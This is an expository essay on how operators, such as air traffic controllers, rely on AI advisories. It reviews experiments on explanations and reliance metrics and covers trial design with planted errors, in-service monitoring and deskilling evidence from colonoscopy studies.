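Software often combines several kinds of data, such as radar tracks and flight plans, and a designer could show the operator the conclusion it draws from each kind. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this by having 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a verdict from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

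The researchers expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, because the conflict would prompt people to look harder. The opposite happened.

| Verdicts from photographs and specifications | Response to the overall verdict | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Accepted it when right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Rejected it when wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
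| Conflict | Accepted it when right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflict | Rejected it when wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were hardly independent. A controller could make the same mistake if a display showed "radar" and "flight plan" both supporting a turn, when both forecasts used the same outdated level for aircraft A.

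Written explanations made people accept more correct verdicts (74.6% versus 69.9%) but did not help them reject wrong ones (37.7% versus 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance). With both additions, overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, which is still below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every verdict.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability. This seems reasonable but needs testing, because in their experiment conflict did not predict errors and participants never found out whether they had been right. If conflicts did predict errors, people might learn to use them as a warning.

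People can also give their own information too much weight. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 members of the public to play an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant saw one symptom and the opinions of up to three human or AI advisers. The symptom and the advisers were each right two times in three, and the participants knew this. A perfect reasoner would give each piece of evidence a weight of 1. On average, participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, human advisers 1.00 and AI advisers 0.87.

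Suppose two AI advisers contradict the symptom. One adviser cancels out the symptom and the other makes their diagnosis 67% likely. With the average weights, the odds in its favor are only

2^(0.87 + 0.87 − 1.41) ≈ 1.26,

or about 56%. A controller who reasons like this will be too slow to accept that the AI has seen something they missed.

In a second experiment, with 50 people, the advisers differed in accuracy, and a bar chart showed each one's accuracy. Participants paid attention to the chart, following a majority of three advisers about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter and about 32% when it was less accurate. But they used the advice too little. Even when the evidence made one diagnosis 99% likely, they chose it only 68% of the time. Combining several votes with several accuracy figures is hard, and controllers shouldn't have to do it while aircraft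 are converging.

### What each kind of information can reveal

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between helping people consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the AI and its reliability. On a controller's display, raw data, predicted outcomes and comparisons help the controller consider the evidence, while stated confidence and known limits help them understand the AI.

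| Information | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | "A at 35,000 feet, entered 4 minutes ago" | Wrong or outdated inputs | Facts that never reached the software |
| Predicted outcome | "B passes C at 8.1 miles" | A turn that is too small or in the wrong direction | Mistakes in the data behind the forecast |
| Comparison with the operator's plan | "No turn: 4.2 miles from C. Left turn: 8.1 miles" | A danger the operator missed, or a turn with no benefit | Mistakes that affect both forecasts |
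| Stated confidence | "90% confident" | Advisories that the system rates as doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Known limits | "Radio instructions not included until entered" | Mistakes in a known type of case | Mistakes in apparently normal cases |

Raw data is the best protection against an outdated input, if the display shows the age of each item. Because raw data takes time to read, the software should show only the items that would change the advisory if their values were different. For example, it should show aircraft A's level if it would no longer advise the turn once A had climbed.

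A predicted outcome is quicker to read, and the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar preview of what would happen if they accepted an advisory. But an exact figure such as "3.3 miles" can make a forecast look trustworthy even when it is based on an outdated level.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one choice over another. Fok and Weld suggest that this could help people check an AI's answer. If an AI has to identify the closest of three exits and draws the path to only one, people can't tell whether the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a controller who is told "this is the safest turn" can easily check that claim only if the display also shows the results of the other turns.

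Operators should be able to compare the advisory with their own plan. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues only partly tests this, because it compared the AI's first choice with its second, regardless of what the participant was thinking. A comparison with the operator's plan is more useful, provided the operator has entered one.

Bansal and colleagues adjusted their review AI's confidence scores to match how often it was right, and people did well with them. But a score that is accurate across all cases can still mislead an operator who disagrees with the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the AI was right 90% of the time overall, but in only 120 (63%) of the 190 cases where the controller disagreed. A display that shows "90% confident" in every case therefore overstates how likely the AI is to be right in disagreements, when the controller most needs to know.

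The trivia teams had the same difficulty. When people and agents disagreed, the decisions that teams based on the agents' confidence were right 52.3% of the time, little better than chance. The agents came from different developers, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Uncertainty information can still help. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, it improved correct rejection of advice more than correct use. A designer should calculate the confidence figure separately for disagreements, using past cases in which operators recorded their own plans.

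Knowing a system's limits helps operators most before the advisory appears. Fok and Weld point out that photographers know automatic exposure can fail in snow, so they override it there without studying each picture. In another part of the trivia game, an agent could answer without the team's approval unless the team had muted it. Teams muted agents up to 30% more on topics where AI tended to do badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the agent had already lost the team points. Operators shouldn't have to discover a system's limits this way if the designer already knows them.

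### Misleading explanations

Fok and Weld describe two ways an explanation can mislead a person. An AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the person sees nothing wrong. It may also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, which leads a person who notices the flaw to reject the answer. For example, a controller who sees that the software has the wrong level for A may dismiss the whole advisory, including a correct warning about C.

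People don't always reject an answer when the reason given for it is bad. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling experiment in which most people who saw a correct answer with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, and a wrong picture with wrong text was especially misleading. When picture and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the answer. Mishra and colleagues found no such benefit from conflict, possibly because each of their explanations supported one verdict and none explained why the verdicts differed.

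Operators may also judge explanations by the wrong features. In the trivia tournament, the agents' answers were more often right when the explanation was coherent and addressed the question, but players were more influenced by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. An explanation full of radar data could similarly impress a controller even if the data had little to do with the turn.

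An explanation can accurately describe how the software reached its answer and still be misleading. "Turn B to avoid A" may be the true reason for the advisory even if the software is wrong about where A is going. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters more that people can verify an explanation than that it describes the AI's reasoning faithfully. This makes sense for the controller, who needs to know whether C is there, but investigators still need the actual reason.

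### The turn that looked unnecessary

The controller who has told A to climb can now work through the proposed turn. Suppose that C has just entered the sector from B's left, at B's level, and will cross B's track at a right angle. Both aircraft are flying at 460 knots. B is 66 miles from the crossing point and C is 60, so B will still be 6 miles short when C gets there. With no wind, the closest distance between them will be

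6 × 460 / √(460² + 460²) ≈ 4.2 miles,

about 8 minutes from now. If B turns left by 5 degrees at once, it will pass behind C with 8.1 miles to spare.

The controller should first check which aircraft the turn is meant to avoid. If the display shows that it is C, they check that C is at B's level and that nobody has given C an instruction that the software doesn't have. If both are true, the turn is justified. The controller can accept it or avoid C in another way, such as moving B to a free level, but can't simply leave B where it is.

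If the display lists only A, the controller checks which level the software is using for A. The turn is no longer needed if the software is using the old level, the pilot has repeated the instruction to climb, and the radar shows A climbing. The controller then rejects the turn and enters A's new level. The software should recalculate and show any remaining conflict, because an advisory that listed only A could have left out C.

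The display might also name both A and C. The controller then has to judge each reason separately, ignoring the one about A and accepting the turn because of C. This would be easier if the display listed each conflict on its own line, with its distance and the age of its data.

But suppose the controller can't confirm C's level, because C's pilot hasn't answered and the neighbouring controller's line is busy. The turn would give 8.1 miles of separation now and 6.2 after four minutes, but only 4.8 after seven, even ignoring the time needed to speak to B's pilot and start the turn. If the unit wants at least 6 miles, to allow for errors in the forecast, the controller has about four and a half minutes to find out C's level. The display could count down to that deadline.

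When the time is up, the controller should choose the action that is safe whether or not C is a threat. If B flies 60 miles at 5 degrees to one side and then 60 miles back, the detour adds less than half a mile. Let *p* be the chance that the conflict with C is real, and suppose that missing it would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary turn. Turning is then the better choice if

1,000*p* > 1 − *p*,

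which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

This argument works only if the turn is safe. A 5-degree right turn would take B within half a mile of C, so "when in doubt, accept" would be an unsafe rule. Before the deadline, the controller must check that the airspace B would turn into is clear, which is usually easier than finding out why the AI proposed the turn. If they can't confirm that it's clear, they should choose an alternative they can check, such as moving B to a level they know is free.

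The controller should also be able to mark the turn as "accepted, reason not confirmed". Otherwise the turn will look like any other accepted advisory in the records, and nobody will check whether C was ever a threat.

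## Test the team before use and check it in service

Acceptance rate and average accuracy can both hide an operator's failure to catch wrong advice. For example, two controllers could each receive 500 advisories, five of them wrong, and accept 495. If the first rejects the five wrong advisories and the second rejects five correct ones, both have an acceptance rate of 99%. Their average accuracy also differs little, because the second controller, who accepted every wrong advisory, still made the right choice in 490 of 500 cases, or 98%.

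Trust questionnaires have a different weakness: they record an attitude. An operator may distrust the software but follow it anyway for lack of time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who worked from the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI. A manager who tries to raise trust scores might therefore favor operators who check less.

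### Two measures of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that do separate the two controllers. The operator records a judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. The measures use only the cases where the operator and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

Relative AI reliance = cases where the operator switched to right advice ÷ all cases where the operator was wrong and the advice was right

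Relative self-reliance = cases where the operator resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the operator was right and the advice was wrong

These are the *a* and *h* from the earlier example with 1,000 decisions. For example, in a small invented trial, controllers judge whether each of 100 pairs of aircraft will lose separation, using either an old display or a new one. Their first judgements are equally good with both displays.

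| First judgement and advice | Cases | Right in the end, old display | Right in the end, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Operator wrong, AI right | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Accuracy is 78% with either display. With the old display, relative AI reliance is 4 out of 12 (33%) and relative self-reliance is 16 out of 22 (73%). With the new display, the figures are 75% and 50%. The new display makes controllers more willing to take advice, whether it is right or wrong. If accepting wrong advice means missing a conflict, the new display is more dangerous. Neither display is much use in this trial, since the controllers were right in 80 cases before they saw any advice.

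Real experiments have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Adding the two measures would hide this. Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points in their used-car experiment, although people became no better at rejecting wrong advice. The score rose because the AI was right three times out of four, so agreeing with it more often usually led to the right answer.

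Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, though the evidence for this rise is borderline. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that people were using the advice differently.

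Neither measure covers the eight cases in the invented trial where controller and AI were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. That is reasonable for measuring reliance, but shared errors still matter, so testers should report separately how often operators corrected them.

### What studies record

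*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025.

| Measure | Experiments using it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 | Right decisions, whatever the advice was |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Wrong advice that people accepted |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Switches to right advice after a wrong first judgement |
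| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Resistance to wrong advice after a right first judgement |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Right advice that people rejected |
| Agreement | 8 | Final decisions that match the AI's |
| Switching | 8 | Changes of mind after seeing the advice |

The table makes the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even in the studies they kept, some researchers count a shared error as over-reliance and others don't. In the invented trial, over-reliance with the new display is 19 out of 30 wrong advisories (63%) if shared errors count, and 11 out of 22 (50%) if they don't. Anyone comparing two products on over-reliance needs to know whether each supplier's figure includes shared errors.

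Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Researchers rarely tracked how reliance develops over time. Kargarnovin and colleagues found that researchers examined performance most often, followed by trust. They call for longer studies in real settings.

Twenty experiments asked people for a judgement before showing them the advice. The two measures require this, so most of the evidence comes from a procedure that many products don't use. If a controller's display will show the proposed turn at once, a trial that always asks controllers for their own judgement before showing it tests a different system.

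### A trial with working controllers

A trial of the conflict adviser should therefore include both procedures. Working controllers would handle simulated traffic based on their own sector. In some sessions they would enter a plan before the advisory appeared, which gives the two measures. In others they would use the display as it will work in service. In a third set they would work without the AI, to show how well they do alone, and the software can process the same traffic by itself.

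The sessions without AI also let testers estimate the harm from wrong advice when nobody has recorded a first judgement. Testers can compare how often people are right with wrong advice and with no advice, as in the experiment with pictures of meals, provided that both groups handle the same traffic. If a controller has to see the same scene twice, the repeat should be disguised, as in the MUFASA experiment.

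The trial team has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. For a prediction, they can run the simulation forward without intervention and see whether the aircraft lose separation. For a manoeuvre, they should accept any solution that keeps the aircraft safely apart, so that an operator who prefers a different safe solution from the AI's isn't marked as under-relying on it. The team should also set the pass mark before seeing any results.

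The software may make few mistakes during the trial, so the team must plant some. These should be realistic, such as an outdated level, a missing aircraft or a turn in the wrong direction. A few should match mistakes that controllers tend to make, to test for shared errors. The team should also include correct advisories that look strange, because otherwise a controller who rejects everything unfamiliar will get a perfect score.

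A trial should include each kind of error in light traffic, in heavy traffic and late in a session. Controllers in MUFASA accepted more advisories when traffic was heavy, so a trial that plants errors only in quiet periods may make the team look safer than it is.

### When errors are rare

If 1% of advisories are wrong, a trial with 500 advisories will contain about five errors. Suppose the controllers catch all five. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

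*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With five errors, that is 45%. A perfect score on five errors therefore can't rule out controllers who miss nearly half of them.

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If controllers catch 59 out of 60 errors instead of all 60, the limit rises from 4.9% to nearly 8%. Whether 5% is good enough depends on traffic. At that rate, a control centre that handles 1,000 advisories a day, ten of them wrong, could miss an error every other day. The formula also assumes each error is an independent test. Sixty errors shown to three controllers give much less information than 60 shown to 60 controllers, because one careless or exceptionally careful person can decide the result.

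Planting 60 errors among 500 advisories creates another problem, because it raises the share of wrong advice from 1% to 12%. Suppose that controllers working alone are wrong in 5% of cases, that their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that there are only two possible answers. When a controller and the AI disagree, the AI would be wrong 16% of the time in service but 72% of the time in the trial. A sensible controller who notices how often the AI fails will keep their own answer much more often in the trial than at work. The trial will then overstate how well controllers resist wrong advice, and may understate how readily they accept correct advice.

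In an extreme case, Schemmer and colleagues tested people with an AI that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but selected the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also means their figures can't predict how people would treat the same AI in ordinary use.

A high rate of planted errors also distorts the accuracy comparison between the team and the AI alone. Suppose controllers with the AI are right in 97% of cases when the advice is right and in 80% when it is wrong. If 12% of the advice is wrong, they score 95.0% and the AI alone scores 88%, so the pair seems to beat the AI. If only 1% is wrong, the same controllers would score 96.8% and the AI 99%. The trial team should recalculate the scores for the error rate they expect in service before claiming complementarity, and then weight the errors by how serious they are.

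One solution is to keep errors close to their natural rate and run a longer trial. At an error rate of 1%, it takes 6,000 advisories to produce 60 errors, or 200 hours in the simulator at 30 advisories an hour. That is expensive, though probably affordable for a system that several countries will use. A cheaper option is to give each of 60 controllers a normal session with one planted error, and to report those results separately. Sessions with many errors can follow, to find out which kinds of mistake controllers miss most. It is fair to tell participants that some advisories may be wrong, but not how many or when.

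### An acceptance review

Reliance measures cover only part of what a unit needs to know before it puts an adviser into service. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) provides a checklist of 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Kirwan points out that a run of accidents involving the new automation followed when screens replaced dials in airliner cockpits, and he wants the industry to prepare better for AI.

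Design teams have tried the requirements on three prototypes. The first directs a lone pilot to the right instruments after a sudden shock, when the pilot may be unable to think clearly for about 20 seconds. The second helps a crew choose a different airport. The third takes over repetitive tasks in a remotely operated control tower unless the controller vetoes them. The teams found the approach acceptable and usable at different stages of design, but nobody has yet shown that systems which meet the requirements have fewer accidents.

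Kirwan intends each requirement to be verifiable with evidence from the system's performance. Reviewers should ask for that evidence, because a company can mark all 165 requirements as met without ever showing a controller a wrong advisory. A review of the conflict adviser based on some of the paper's main concerns might look like this.

| Concern | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Did working controllers shape the system? | Their comments, and the design changes that followed |
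| Autonomy | Who can choose, send and cancel a turn? | Simulator runs in which controllers cancel at the last moment |
| Detecting AI errors | How many wrong advisories do controllers catch? | Both reliance measures, with their uncertainty, in light and heavy traffic |
| Staff competence | Can controllers run the sector if the AI fails? | Sessions without the AI, before approval and at intervals afterwards |
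| Well-being | Does the system leave controllers overloaded or bored? | Workload ratings, response times and interviews |
| Organisational readiness | Who reads the logs, and who can switch the system off? | Named people with time set aside for the work |

A failure in one row should not be averaged with the results in the others. A tool should not enter service if controllers miss a third of the wrong turns it suggests, even if they like it and it lowers their workload.

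EASA's guidance for designers and developers covers some of the same topics, but Kirwan also includes organisational practices, competence and well-being, which can affect whether staff notice the AI's errors. This wider scope matters most for the last row of the table, because a control centre can buy a well-designed adviser without assigning anyone to find out how controllers use it.

### Reading the record in service

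Once the system is in use, the software should log each advisory, the data behind it, the display the controller saw, the controller's response and the time it took. Someone should also establish the outcome of every override. Replaying the traffic with the rejected advisory shows whether the controller avoided an error, chose between two safe plans, or turned down a better one. The FAA's early figures for SMART, its traffic-flow planning tool, included the flights it had helped reroute but not the recommendations people refused.

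Counting overrides is not enough to check the team in service, because the count misses wrong advisories that controllers accept. Suppose controllers at a centre reject 8% of advisories in January and 3% in June. The fall could mean that the advisories improved or that controllers accepted more of the wrong ones.

| | January | June, if the software has improved | June, if controllers check less |
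|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| All rejections | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong advisories rejected | 160 | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 40 | 12 | 140 |

Controllers still catch 80% of the software's errors if it has improved, but 30% if they are checking less. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so reviewers also have to look at accepted advisories. A random sample of 300 accepted advisories would contain about four wrong ones if controllers were checking less, and probably none if the software had improved. Reviewers should give the results to the controllers, who otherwise rarely learn whether they or the AI was right.

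Teams find it hard to notice slow changes in the way they work. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues warn of "drift into failure", in which an organisation moves gradually towards its safety limits while nothing goes wrong. They give the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after 17 years without a fatal shuttle accident. They suggest that software could search months of radio calls, flight paths and response times for riskier habits that have become normal. This is still only a concept, and people would have to judge whether a new habit is dangerous or an improvement.

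Managers should monitor workload for a similar reason. Torsi and colleagues report that in preliminary simulations, CODA, the adaptive assistant, reduced the workload controllers felt in dense traffic and helped them detect conflicts sooner. But a centre that sees workload fall may respond by giving each controller more aircraft, which would use up the time the AI saved and leave less for checking. Managers should therefore track the traffic per controller and the time available for each advisory along with workload ratings.

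### Skill without the AI

An operator who always works with the AI may lose the ability to work without it and to tell when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

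*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

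The study's design can't establish that a few months with AI made experienced doctors worse, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

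When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than they found without AI in the same months but less than they had found before they had the tool. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up the difference. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that busier doctors had less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized trials.

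Later studies have not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
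|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be only slightly smaller than the Polish one. The two studies also tested slightly different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and working without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone.

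*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a third study, in which 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The risk of losing skill is plausible and worth measuring, but these studies don't justify telling physicians or controllers that AI will make them worse.

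A control centre can measure this loss of skill more reliably than the Polish hospitals could. It should test controllers without the AI before introducing it, using simulated traffic of known difficulty, and repeat the test at intervals with equally difficult traffic. Some of the repeat tests should come in the middle of normal work with the AI, since the loss may appear only while controllers are used to having help. The tests also give controllers practice at finding conflicts and planning solutions themselves. Nobody knows yet how much practice is enough, so a centre should increase it if the results start to fall.

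### Approving without deciding

An operator can approve hundreds of advisories a day without being in the decision loop. These signs suggest that it is happening:

- The operator responds as quickly to difficult advisories as to easy ones, or too quickly to have read the display.
- Rejections almost disappear when traffic is heavy.
- The operator accepts advisories that carry a warning about old data as readily as any others.
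- The operator hardly ever adjusts an advisory or opens the data behind it.
- A few minutes after accepting a turn, the operator can't say which other aircraft it was for.
- In the simulator, the operator accepts planted errors in situations that they handle correctly without the AI.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. An experienced controller may accept a routine turn in two seconds because they had already planned the same one. The simulator result is the hardest to explain away, since it shows that the operator had the skill to make the right decision but followed the AI instead. If several signs appear together, a supervisor should first check the traffic and staffing, because an operator with too little time to check the AI's advice will show the same signs as one who has stopped trying.

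This affects who should answer for a bad decision. EASA leaves accountability for an advisory system with the people who use it, and a controller who ignores a clear warning should expect to explain why. But a controller who had eight seconds and a display showing the wrong level for aircraft A had no real decision to make. In that case, the manager who set the staffing, the supplier who knew about the fault and the official who approved the system based on five errors should have to answer too. The Überlingen investigators blamed the company as well as the controller's late reaction. Liability law differs between countries, but investigators will always need the log to establish what the operator could have known and done in the time available.

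Managers should be careful about using the same log to discipline people. A controller who gets into trouble for rejecting correct advisories, but never for accepting wrong ones, is safest accepting everything. The centre should judge both kinds of error by the same standard and focus on patterns across many decisions. It should also name one person who can suspend the system and agree beforehand on what would trigger a suspension, such as controllers missing more planted errors than in the original trial.
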